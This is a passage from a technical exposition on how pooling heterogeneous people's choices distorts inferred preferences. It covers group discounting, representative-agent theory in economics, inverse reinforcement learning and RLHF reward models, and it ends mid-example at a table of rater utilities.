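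Majority voting produces a different apparent irrationality. This happens if the group has a third member whose factor really is 0.5 and also votes on a third stream, (12, 4, 13). The impatient and patient members prefer (11, 4, 16) to (10, 10, 10). The impatient and middle members prefer (12, 4, 13) to (11, 4, 16). The middle and patient members prefer (10, 10, 10) to (12, 4, 13). An observer who saw only the vote results would attribute circular preferences to the group, although each member ranks the streams consistently. So the median member's discount factor does not represent the group's votes on whole streams, even though it gives the median value of a single delayed payment.

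### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv tested how people combine other people's time preferences. Sixty participants each chose between payments for a group of three, without affecting their own earnings. The researchers set each member's discount factor by making later consumption worth less money. In one choice, a member with a factor of 0.2 and a member with a factor of 0.9 could receive either 105 each immediately or a later amount worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. The third member got 80 either way. When both options were delayed, the earlier one paid the two members 21 and 95, and the later one paid them 6 and 130.

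A planner who maximises the total picks the earlier option at first (210 to 176) and the later option when both are delayed (136 to 116). More than a third of participants made both of these choices. Across all such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one participant was time-consistent. Judging by all 38 decisions, just under a third seemed to care only about the total, while the rest also disliked inequality.

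Nobody in this experiment had to wait for anything, and most participants saw only the resulting payments. This design deliberately kept the participants' own impatience out of the results, so the experiment is good evidence that present bias can come from adding up the interests of consistent people. It doesn't show how much of the present bias in ordinary life arises this way.

### Does the group really change its mind?

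Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the theorem runs together three properties:

- *Time consistency*: a plan that is best today is still best when tomorrow comes.
- *Time invariance*: the ranking of possible futures does not depend on the date at which someone evaluates them.
- *Stationarity*: on any given date, delaying two options equally does not change which is better.

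Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it cannot be both time consistent and time invariant. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes invariance, so a group that keeps its plans by changing its members' weights over time does not count as time consistent.

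Millner and Heal show that for the group to keep to its plans, member i's weight at date τ must be proportional to w_i γ_i^τ, where w_i is the member's starting weight and γ_i is their discount factor. In the example with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, equal weights today become 64% and 36% after a year. The group planned to wait two years for €135 rather than take €100 after one. After the first year, the €135 is worth €102 to the group under the new weights, so it still waits. Under equal weights the €135 would be worth €94.50, and the group would take the €100 instead.

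These shifting weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each member's utility over a whole lifetime, including past consumption. Millner and Heal illustrate this with twins who inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ada spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later ignores the past, finds that Bertha has more left, and gives some of it to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, which favours time consistency within a fixed group. For decisions that pass between generations, such as how fast a nation should extract its oil, Millner and Heal consider time invariance more realistic, because each generation decides afresh.

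Their objection to the theorem's interpretation is convincing, but the weights that keep a group consistent shift heavily towards its most patient member. In the example, the patient member has 99.7% of the weight after ten years. Pakhnin describes a related result for economies in which each person consumes separately. In every Pareto-optimal allocation, the consumption of everyone except the most patient person eventually falls towards zero, even if the others are only slightly less patient. Pakhnin concludes that Pareto optimality is a problematic goal when people discount differently.

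Millner and Heal also point out that the laboratory study tested only stationarity, because participants made one-off choices. To test time consistency, a study would pay the group the first payment of its chosen stream and then let the planner choose again. In a 2014 study of real households, Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model with one discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one with weights that shift in the way Millner and Heal describe.

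Similarly, a planner that uses pooled weights of 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 will carry out its original plan if it counts delays from the day it made the plan. If it restarts the count each day, it will abandon plans that no demonstrator would have abandoned.

### Averaged learning curves and averaged risk attitudes

The calculation with two discount factors also describes learning. Suppose each practice session multiplies errors by 0.9 for half the learners and by 0.5 for the other half. After one, two and three sessions, average errors are 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 of the original level. The average learner seems to improve quickly and then slow down, although each real learner's errors fall by a constant proportion. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, average errors after t sessions follow the power curve 1/(1 + t), although each individual's curve is exponential.

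Averaging can also make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose one of ten pupils grasps a rule in each session, and each pupil always answers wrongly before grasping it and correctly afterwards. The share of correct answers then rises by ten percentage points a session. A model of a single gradual learner fitted to these data would give a 40% chance of an error in session 6 even after a correct answer in session 5, but a real pupil who answered correctly in session 5 would make no more errors. The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's average curve does not reveal the shape of individual curves. He still thought group curves were useful, because a precise hypothesis about individuals implies a shape for the average that researchers can check.

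The same thing happens with attitudes to risk. Suppose people who all maximise expected utility state how much a chance of winning €100 is worth to them. Half are cautious, with utility equal to the square root of the money they receive, and half enjoy risk, with utility equal to the square of that amount.

| Chance of €100 | Expected value | Cautious half | Risk-loving half | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
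| 5% | €5.00 | €0.25 | €22.36 | €11.31 |
| 50% | €50.00 | €25.00 | €70.71 | €47.86 |
| 95% | €95.00 | €90.25 | €97.47 | €93.86 |

The cautious people underpay at all odds and the risk-lovers always overpay. A least-squares fit to everybody's prices converges to the last column, which describes a person who overpays for long shots and underpays for near-certainties, a pattern neither group shows. Psychologists usually explain this pattern by a tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

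If every prize were €100, an analyst could explain the averages by giving one expected-utility maximiser an oddly shaped utility function. But here the prices are the same percentage of the prize whatever its size. Among expected-utility maximisers, only those with power utilities price gambles this way, and their prices are always below, always equal to or always above the expected value. An analyst who varies the prize would therefore reject expected utility for this population, even though everyone in it obeys the theory. Asking each person about both long shots and near-certainties would reveal the mistake.

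### Players who seem to learn only from their own payoffs

In experiments on repeated games, economists compare two accounts of how people learn. In *reinforcement learning*, which has a narrower meaning here than in computer science, players repeat whatever has paid off for them. In *belief learning*, they predict what their opponents will do and respond to that, so they also consider what their other options would have paid. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, shows that if players differ in their parameters, pooled estimation can be severely biased in favour of reinforcement learning. The bias affects both comparisons of the two models' fit and estimates from hybrid models that combine them.

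The likely mechanism resembles spurious habit. A player's past earnings depend on that player's own choices, so they carry information about lasting differences between players, whereas the payoffs each option would have given depend only on the opponent and carry no such information.

An example with differing tastes shows how large the effect can be. In each round, the opponent's move decides whether A or B pays €1, with equal chances, and the other option pays nothing. Every player is the simplest kind of belief learner and expects the opponent to repeat the last move. The option that paid in the last round therefore gains 1 in the log-odds of being chosen, whether or not the player chose it then. Half the players also have a lasting taste for A of strength c, and the other half have an equally strong, lasting taste for B.

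The analyst fits a hybrid model that leaves out tastes. In this model, a chosen option's value increases by its payoff, and an unchosen option's value increases by a weight times the payoff it would have brought. The weight is 1 for belief learning and 0 for reinforcement learning. The true weight is 1 in every row of the table.

| Strength of taste (c) | Repeat choice after winning | Repeat choice after losing | Pooled estimate of weight |
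|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 30% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 76% | 38% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 84% | 62% | 0.00 |

Players with strong tastes often stay with a losing option because they like it. The hybrid model can fit this behavior only if they ignore what the other option would have paid, so the estimated weight on that payoff falls to zero.

Letting parameters vary between players helps only if the analyst lets the right ones vary. In the last row, even a separate hybrid model for each player would give a weight of zero, because every player repeats 84% of winning choices and 62% of losing ones. One taste parameter for the whole population would not help, since the opposed tastes cancel. Giving each player a taste parameter restores the weight of 1. Wilcox found that estimators that let parameters vary randomly between players greatly reduced the bias compared with pooling, even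 when the assumed model of the variation was wrong.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, took Wilcox's result to mean that assuming a representative agent can produce some of the conclusions in this literature. Other conclusions hold without that assumption. Bland, in *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction*, refitted a hybrid model to an experiment in which people played up to 80 rounds of a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The weight on payoffs from unchosen options was 0.007 in the pooled fit and averaged 0.072 when the model let players differ. This tenfold increase is in the direction Wilcox's result predicts, but the weight is still close to zero, so reinforcement learning remains the better description of those players.

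### One reward and several planning horizons

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a known discount factor, but no single factor is right for demonstrators who share a reward and plan over different horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* gives the example of intensive-care teams that differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators. The more aggressive teams may want the same outcomes as the others but put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's condition.

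To see how assuming a common discount factor distorts the inferred reward, suppose everyone values a small prize at 2 and a large one at 4, and chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1. The small prize is available immediately, and the large one is some steps away. Half the demonstrators discount each step by 0.9 and half by 0.5. Overall, they choose the large prize 67% of the time when it is one step away and 45% when it is three steps away. The table shows the rewards an analyst would infer from these two percentages under different assumptions about the common discount factor.

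| Assumed factor | Small prize | Large prize | Ratio | Predicted choice of large prize, 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards and factors | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 4.03 | 5.25 | 1.3 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.07 | 2.51 | 2.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.39 | 4.7 | 38% |

Each of the three fits reproduces both shares exactly. The large prize seems hardly better than the small one if the analyst assumes too much patience, and almost five times as good if the analyst assumes too little. Using the average of the two true factors, 0.7, gives the most accurate ratio, but the sizes of both rewards and the predicted choice at 20 steps are still wrong.

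Estimating the common discount factor from more data makes the estimated reward ratio less accurate. When the large prize is two steps away, 52% choose it, and the only common factor that fits all three distances is 0.49. The impatient half stops choosing the large prize once it is more than a few steps away, while the patient half keeps choosing it, so the pooled share falls quickly and then slowly. A single agent with a constant discount factor can match this pattern only by caring little about the small prize and being very impatient, and the fitted agent is slightly more impatient than even the impatient half.

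An analyst who knows who gave each demonstration can also estimate the demonstrators' discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* assigns each expert a separate factor and infers the factors together with the shared reward. In a small task with two experts, every pair of factors tested had exactly one reward (up to a constant) that reproduced both experts' behaviour perfectly. About 40% of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks, so a perfect fit did not show that the factors were right. In each of three test tasks with three experts, only the true factors had any reward that fitted. A third expert adds more constraints than unknowns, so the analyst can rule out the wrong factors.

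## Representative agents in economics

Economists have often deliberately fitted one agent to many people, and they have argued for more than a century about what that agent represents. In 1890 Alfred Marshall invented a "representative firm" to describe the supply of an industry whose firms differed. *Retrospectives* (Hartley, 1996) recounts how economists abandoned the idea after critics argued that it ignored important differences and could not account for growth. The idea returned after 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that equations summarising past behaviour fail when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. Economists therefore wanted to model people's preferences, which a new tax should not change. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards instead of copying behaviour for much the same reason.

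A model of millions of different people is hard to solve, so economists replaced them with a *representative agent*, a single imagined decision-maker whose choices stand for everyone's. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, adds that economists wanted markets in their models to settle at one predictable set of prices, which a single textbook consumer guarantees but a population does not. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the total demand of perfectly rational consumers can take almost any form. A group can buy x when it could have afforded y, and later buy y when it could have afforded x, which no textbook consumer would do.

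### When one agent is exact

Suppose person i has income y_i and spends x_i(p, y_i) on food at prices p. A representative agent with the total income Y = Σ y_i should spend the same total on food as the real people do, however they divide the income. Now take a small amount ε from person j and give it to person i. Total income stays the same, so the representative's spending does too. The real total changes by

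ε (∂x_i/∂y_i − ∂x_j/∂y_j),

which must therefore be zero for every pair of people. One term depends only on i's income and the other only on j's. Since the two incomes can vary separately, both terms must equal a number b(p) that does not depend on anybody's income. Each person's spending is then a straight line in income, and the lines add up:

x_i = a_i(p) + b(p) y_i, so X = Σ a_i(p) + b(p) Y.

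*Gorman's condition*, which the economist William Gorman set out in 1953, must hold for a population's total demand to be treated as that of one representative consumer, however income is distributed. People may differ in the amount they spend regardless of income, but they must all divide an extra euro in the same way, which few populations do. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) concludes that Gorman's representative "almost never exists", apart from special cases such as a population with identical tastes whose budget shares do not change with income.

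A small example shows what happens when the condition fails. Two people each have an income of 100. One always spends 80% of their income on food, and the other always spends 20%. A government then moves 50 from the first person to the second.

| | Income before | Food before | Income after | Food after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Second person | 100 | 20 | 150 | 30 |
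| Total | 200 | 100 | 200 | 70 |

The representative agent still has an income of 200 and faces the same prices, but now spends 70 on food instead of 100. The only explanation within the model is that the agent's taste changed, lowering its food share from 50% to 35%, although neither person's taste has changed. The drop of 30 equals the 50 of income that moved between the two people times the 0.6 difference in their food shares.

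A single agent can still represent a group exactly if the division of income never changes. If both people always receive half of the total income, their combined food spending is always half of that total, whatever the prices or the total. A household that shares its income to maximise its joint welfare also behaves like one consumer under mild assumptions. These cases allow people to have different tastes, but they restrict the policies an analyst can study, because many policies aim to change how income is divided.

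### Kirman's critique

Kirman argues that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". His first objection is that individual rationality and group rationality do not imply each other. Rational people can produce inconsistent total demand, as the theorems of the 1970s show, and people who do not maximise anything can produce orderly total demand. Kirman cites a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont that total demand is well behaved if people's preferences are spread out enough and everybody keeps to a budget.

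Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that a group of nearly identical people need not behave like one person. Even if people have identical preferences and almost equal incomes, their total demand can take nearly any form. This is a worst case, because the result allows preferences under which spending changes sharply with income. In the commute example, the demonstrators' choices changed smoothly with their weights, so when the weights were close together, the pooled fit was close to their average.

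Kirman also objects that a representative agent who matches the population's choices today may not match them after a reform that affects people differently. Kupiec and Sharpe studied a rule that limits how much people can borrow to buy shares and constrains only some investors. The representative investor after the rule differs from the one before it, so applying the rule to the original investor gives misleading results.

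Economic theories are also hard to test with a one-agent model, because if the model fails, either the theory or the assumption of one agent may be wrong. For example, total consumption responds less to income than economists expected from people who plan over their lifetimes. To explain this, researchers proposed increasingly elaborate forecasting by the representative agent. Clarida reproduced the weak response with a population of ordinary planners of different ages. Lippi showed that a total can appear to depend on incomes from the distant past even when each person considers only the current or previous period. In the same way, pooled choice records can suggest habits that no individual had.

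### Better for the representative, worse for everyone

Kirman's most serious objection is that a representative agent can prefer situation A to situation B even though every real person prefers B to A. This can happen even when the agent matches total demand at every price and income. The averaged discount factor in the previous section also contradicted a unanimous preference, but it did not have to reproduce anyone's choices.

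*Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) constructs an example with two people who have equal incomes and buy two goods. When the price of one good doubles, each person needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but the representative agent needs only 12% more. If a government doubled the price and raised both incomes by 40%, both people would be worse off, but a planner using the representative agent's preferences would conclude that they had gained.

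The error builds up gradually. The compensation an agent needs is calculated by raising the price in small steps and adding enough income at each step to cover the higher cost of what the agent currently buys. This keeps a single person exactly as well off. When two people split the compensation equally, one gets slightly too much and the other slightly too little. The people in Jerison's example buy much less of the good as soon as they fall below their original standard of living, so the one who received too little cuts back. This makes the next payment smaller, and soon both people have fallen behind. They then almost stop buying the good, so further price rises seem to require hardly any compensation.

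A representative agent's preferences can reproduce total demand exactly and still reverse a ranking that everyone in the population agrees on. This is the most extreme case of a fitted reward that nobody holds, and data on total demand cannot reveal it.

Jerison also shows that the reversal is usually small. Suppose the representative agent spends half its income on each of two goods and the price of one doubles. The agent then needs 41% more income to be as well off as before. With 50% more, the group could still buy its original total, so any larger rise would leave at least one person better off. With less than 33% more, the group could have bought its new total at the old prices with money left over, so at least one person must be worse off. If the same percentage rise exactly compensates everyone, it must lie between 33% and 50%, so the income calculated for the representative agent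 is within about 6% of the correct income.

In two examples with preferences common in macroeconomics, the largest reversals Jerison found were 2.2% and just under 3.4%. The 56% gap in the two-person example (1.75/1.12) requires unusual preferences, under which, for instance, people buy more of a good when its price rises. Kirman is right that matching total demand does not justify using the representative's preferences to judge welfare, but Jerison's bounds suggest that the resulting error is modest in most macroeconomic models. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) further examines the conditions that cause the reversal.

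### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Gorman asked whether one agent can reproduce total demand. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask whether that agent can have the same kind of preferences as the people it represents. Everybody's utility comes from one family, V(x; a), where x is what the person receives and a is a parameter that differs between people, such as patience or aversion to risk. A representative agent has some parameter ā for which

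Σ λ_i V(x_i; a_i) = V(Σ λ_i x_i; ā)

for every allocation, where the weights λ_i add up to 1. The agent's utility from the average allocation must equal the average of people's utilities.

If utility is smooth, a short calculation shows what this requires. Give person i slightly more. The left side rises by λ_i V′(x_i; a_i), where V′ is the value of one more unit, and the right side rises by λ_i V′(x̄; ā), where x̄ is the average allocation. The two values of an extra unit must therefore be equal. Now change what somebody else receives. This moves x̄ but not x_i, so the value of an extra unit cannot depend on x̄. It must be the same number, c, for everybody at every level:

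V(x; a) = c·x + h(a).

Jackson and Yariv prove, without assuming smoothness, that a representative agent exists only if utility is linear in the allocation and the parameter does no more than add a separate term. People can therefore differ in the parameter only if the difference doesn't affect their choices between allocations.

The condition rules out most of the utility functions that economists use, including logarithmic utility, exponential discounting, prospect theory, and utility with constant relative or constant absolute risk aversion. The condition is strict partly because the equation must hold for every allocation, including ones that no government or market would produce. The theorem therefore does not apply to a household that always shares its income optimally.

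A weaker condition applies when everybody receives the same thing, such as a public park. The average of V(x; a_i) must then equal V(x; ā) for every mix of parameters. Under mild assumptions, this holds exactly when

V(x; a) = h(a) f(x) + g(x).

Averaging utilities does not preserve constant relative risk aversion when people differ in how risk-averse they are. Suppose a person's utility from wealth x is (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), so their relative risk aversion is a at every x. If half the population has a = 0.2 and half has a = 0.8, the average utility has a relative risk aversion of 0.76 at x = 0.01, 0.50 at x = 1 and 0.24 at x = 100. An analyst who treated this average as one person's utility would conclude that people become less risk-averse as they get richer, although nobody's relative risk aversion depends on wealth.

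Jackson and Yariv list utilities that fall with the distance from a favourite point among those that have no representative within the same family, but some of these failures are harmless. In the two-target example, the average of the two quadratic rewards is another quadratic reward plus a constant. The average of −|x − 1| and −|x + 1|, by contrast, is flat between the two targets, unlike either group's reward. A representative always exists if the family is broad enough, such as all concave functions, but its utility may look quite different from the utilities it averages.

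### Parameters that move when policy moves

In the food example, a transfer lowers the representative's food share from 50% to 35%, so this preference parameter depends on policy. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, measured the same effect in a simulated economy that resembles the United States. All households have the same unchanging preferences but differ in productivity and savings. They cannot fully insure against bad luck, and each quarter they work either a fixed number of hours or not at all.

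Chang and colleagues simulated the economy under six tax and spending policies and, for each policy, fitted a one-household model to 2,500 quarters of total output, consumption and employment. The table shows the estimated *labour-supply elasticity*, which measures how strongly hours respond to the wage. It also compares the true effects of each policy change with 90% prediction intervals from a one-household model fitted to 200 quarters under the original policy. The table gives welfare effects as equivalent percentage changes in consumption.

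| Policy | Estimated elasticity | Hours: true change | Hours: predicted | Welfare: true change | Welfare: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.14 | | | | |
| Labour tax cut from 29% to 22% | 1.44 | +6.1% | +3.0 to +3.2% | +4.5% | +6.6 to +6.7% |
| Capital tax raised from 35% to 47% | 2.23 | −0.2% | −0.3% | −2.6% | −3.5 to −3.3% |
| Transfers raised from 36% to 50% of spending | 3.58 | −5.5% | −3.2 to −3.0% | +5.8% | +3.1 to +3.2% |
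| Policy of 1960 | 1.22 | +9.4% | +5.2 to +5.5% | −3.1% | +0.2 to +0.4% |
| Policy of 2004 | 2.10 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +4.1% | +3.8% |

The elasticity in each household's preferences is always 0.4. The fitted household's elasticity ranges from 1.22 to 3.58 because it measures how many households are close to indifferent between working and not working. Lower labour taxes bring most of those households into work, so fewer remain who would respond to a further change in wages. Higher transfers have the opposite effect.

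The prediction errors were large enough to change the policy advice. Raising transfers was the best policy for the simulated households, but the fitted household preferred the labour tax cut. The 1960 policy was the worst for the simulated households, but the model predicted a slight gain. The narrow intervals did not reflect these errors because they allowed for uncertainty about the parameters but not for the parameters changing with the policy.

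The one-household model fitted the simulated data much better than a flexible statistical model did, by a factor of e²³ in the odds, so its error was not visible in the fit either. It fitted well partly because it included *preference shocks*, random shifts in how much the household dislikes work or values the present. These shocks accounted for 38% of the variation in hours with 200 quarters of data and 47% with 2,500, although no simulated household's preferences ever shifted. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) similarly concludes that a single household can explain the totals from a simulated population only if its utility is unstable or not concave, which economists also often find with real American data.

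### The case for one agent

A simulation can show that these biases are possible and how they arise, but their size depends on the details of the economy. When Chang and colleagues let households choose any number of hours, the estimated elasticity was 0.37 or 0.38 under all three policies they tried, close to the true 0.4, and the preference shocks nearly vanished. The households still differed in wealth and productivity, so the one-agent model had failed because of all-or-nothing work combined with limited insurance, not because of inequality alone. Even with all-or-nothing work, the model was reasonably accurate about the capital tax, which barely changed who worked.

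Wrong parameters can still lead to good advice. Chang and colleagues describe a study by Cogley and Yagihashi in which a simplified model of price-setting had parameters that changed with monetary policy, but its recommendations worked well in the simulated economy that produced the data. Jerison notes that records of total demand over time rarely violate the consistency expected of a single consumer, so one agent often describes the totals adequately. A one-agent model is also much easier to solve and estimate. These advantages help explain why the one-agent assumption remains common in demand estimation, according to *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025), although it generally fails even when individual demand is linear.

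One case matters especially for inferring rewards. Suppose everybody shares the same basic value μ_j for option j, and each person adds an individual taste drawn from the Gumbel distribution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes fitting a reward to such a population from the share of people who choose each option. Now imagine one agent who divides a single unit among the options in shares x_j to maximise

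Σ_j μ_j x_j − Σ_j x_j log x_j.

The second term is the entropy of the shares and rewards variety. Setting the derivatives equal gives shares proportional to exp(μ_j), the softmax rule with β = 1, so this agent matches the population exactly. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) recounts a theorem by Hofbauer and Sandholm that extends this result beyond the Gumbel distribution to any population with continuously varying tastes, provided the agent has a suitable preference for variety.

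Nobody in the population likes variety, since each person takes a favourite option. But the representative agent's maximum utility, log Σ_j exp(μ_j), equals people's average utility from their favourites, apart from a constant. The agent therefore matches the population's welfare as well as its choices. Dubé, Joo and Kim prove in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* that the welfare match holds for a broad class of such models. Pooling does no harm here because the differences between people are unrelated to the features of the options.

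### What carries over to pooled demonstrations

Total demand in an economy depends on budgets and prices. When one person gains income, another may lose it, and a change in prices changes everybody's purchasing power. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* attributes the irregular behaviour of total demand more to unrestricted changes in income than to the variety of preferences. Demonstrators have no shared budget, and one driver's choice of route does not normally limit another's, so Gorman's condition and the theorems about total demand do not apply directly to them.

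Fitting one flexible reward to pooled demonstrations cannot produce Kirman's reversal within a single menu, because the fit preserves any ranking that all types share. The reversal can return when an analyst adds up rewards from separate decisions. Suppose a council asks residents whether to build each of three road schemes. The residents form three equal groups, and each gains 5 from a different scheme and loses 2 from each of the other two. With β = 1, 99.3% of a group says yes to its favourite and 11.9% says yes to each of the others.

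Every scheme therefore gets 41% support, and the pooled reward for each is log(0.411/0.589), or −0.36. Building all three is worth −1.08 under the pooled reward, so a planner using it would build none. Yet every resident would gain 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 from all three. If the council had offered a choice between all three and none, 73% of residents would have chosen all three, but the pooled reward predicts 25%. The pooled reward gives strong likes too little weight because each person can say yes only once, however much they want a scheme.

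A reward function fitted to pooled demonstrators also depends on policy, because policy changes how often each demonstrator visits a state, much as a transfer changes how much each household can spend. When the town road closed in an earlier example, a different mix of drivers reached the junction, and the pooled forecast failed although no driver's tastes had changed. The pooled value of time also changed with the toll, as the fitted household's elasticity did with taxes.

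Jackson and Yariv's condition for shared outcomes is easier to meet in reward inference than in economics. Rewards that are linear in features satisfy it, because their average is linear in the same features, with the average weights. A representative reward therefore exists, but a pooled fit does not generally recover it, because the fit averages behaviour instead of rewards. In the road-scheme example, the average weight on each scheme is +1/3, but the pooled fit gives −0.36.

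Apesteguia and Ballester prove in *Stochastic Representative Agent* that a mixture of softmax choosers is not generally a softmax chooser. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to the bus by odds of 8 to 1, and the other half prefer the bus by the same odds. Overall, car and bus each get half the commuters. If a tram opens that everyone values exactly as much as the bus, the car's share falls to about 43%, and the bus and tram get about 29% each. A single softmax agent who was indifferent between car and bus would instead choose each of the three a third of the time.

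Pooled comparisons can be circular, like the majority votes in the previous section. Si gives the example of the Condorcet paradox, in which three equal groups rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, so two-thirds majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. A softmax reward fitted with equal weight on all three comparisons gives every option the same value.

Apesteguia and Ballester also show that random utility models, in which each choice comes from a preference ranking drawn at random, do have a representative agent. That agent is a distribution over rankings, and it reproduces the circular choices above by drawing each ranking a third of the time. An analyst who accepts this agent can still predict the choice shares but no longer has a single reward function. Judging whether a policy is good for people requires more information about how they differ. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) shows that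 data on the variance of demand across consumers, as well as the average, make it possible to test whether a representative consumer's welfare is a fair guide to the population's.

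## Pooled preference comparisons in language-model training

Companies that build chatbots fit pooled rewards on a very large scale. A language model that has only learned to continue text is not yet a useful assistant, so developers adjust it by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

1. Raters read a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, a neural network that gives every answer a score, to all the raters' choices.
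3. Further training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options with β = 1. Under this model, the log-odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal the difference between the answers' scores, r(A) − r(B).

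The reward model normally receives the prompt and the answers but not the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choices without reaching the reward model *hidden context*. This can also include the instructions the rater followed or a passing lapse of judgement. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the few who most need the information are less likely to get it.

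### Votes without strength

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and 40% prefer B by 10. If each rater gives their less-preferred answer a utility of 0, the average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. When raters always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the pooled score puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The score would be the same if the 40% preferred B by 1,000 units or by 0.01.

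No method can reliably rank answers by average utility from pooled comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that compare the same pair of answers, A and B. Everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half the raters value B at 3 and the rest at −1. In the second, half value it at 1 and the rest at −3. Each answer wins half the comparisons in both populations, but B's average utility is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Any ranking computed from the comparisons is therefore wrong for at least one population.

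Raters who sometimes choose the answer they like less reveal more about the strength of their preferences than raters who always choose the one they like more, because they choose the less-liked answer less often when they care more. The table shows the 60/40 example for raters who follow the softmax rule with different values of β.

| Raters' β | Share choosing A | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
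| 0.1 | 42.3% | −0.31 |
| 1 | 43.9% | −0.25 |
| 2 | 52.8% | +0.11 |
| No mistakes | 60.0% | +0.41 |

At β = 0.1, dividing the fitted lead by β gives −3.1, close to the true difference of −3.4. For small differences, the probability of a choice changes almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging utilities. As β rises, strong preferences get too little weight, as in the road-scheme example, and A comes out ahead once β exceeds about 1.6.

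Noise in raters' choices therefore only partly corrects the bias. At β = 1, a split of 75% to 25% would put A ahead by 0.19, although B would have the higher average utility, at 2.5 compared with 0.75 for A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility without information about the raters, even when their choices are noisy. For example, if one rater in a thousand prefers A by 1,000 units and the rest are indifferent, A is better by 1 unit on average but wins only 50.05% of comparisons.

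*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes results showing that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to recover the mix of types, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. This again requires a record of which choices came from the same rater.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's worst-case loss as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume softmax raters. When each rater makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about β/2, and a method that maximises the pooled score has one of at least about β. In the 60/40 example with utilities divided by 10 and β = 20, maximising the pooled score selects A and achieves an average utility of 0.06 instead of 0.4,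 a ratio of 6.7. If the trained model must also stay close to the original one, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with β. These results give little information about typical losses.

Training a language model on the fitted scores can magnify a small lead. Halpern and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k r), where r is the answer's score and k sets how strongly training follows the score. If the original model wrote A and B equally often and k = 10, a score lead of 0.41 for A would make the trained model write A 98% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer B.

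Many developers replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before fitting the reward function. If most votes favor response A over response B, A then wins every recorded comparison between them, and only a penalty on large scores stops the gap between their scores from growing without limit.

### More than two answers

When raters compare several answers to a prompt, the pooled score ranks them by *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. If p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win, the Borda count of answer a among n answers is

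BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b).

An answer's Borda count is the chance that it beats an answer picked at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking answers by the reward model's score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, whatever hidden context produced the choices. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

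The argument is short. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)). At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero, which gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b).

Thus each answer wins as often in the fitted model as in the data, much as a maximum-entropy fit matches feature expectations. The right side is n times the Borda count of a. The left side is the same strictly increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

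An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that the result can differ from both the majority's choice and average utility. Three groups of raters, who never make mistakes, value three answers as follows.

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
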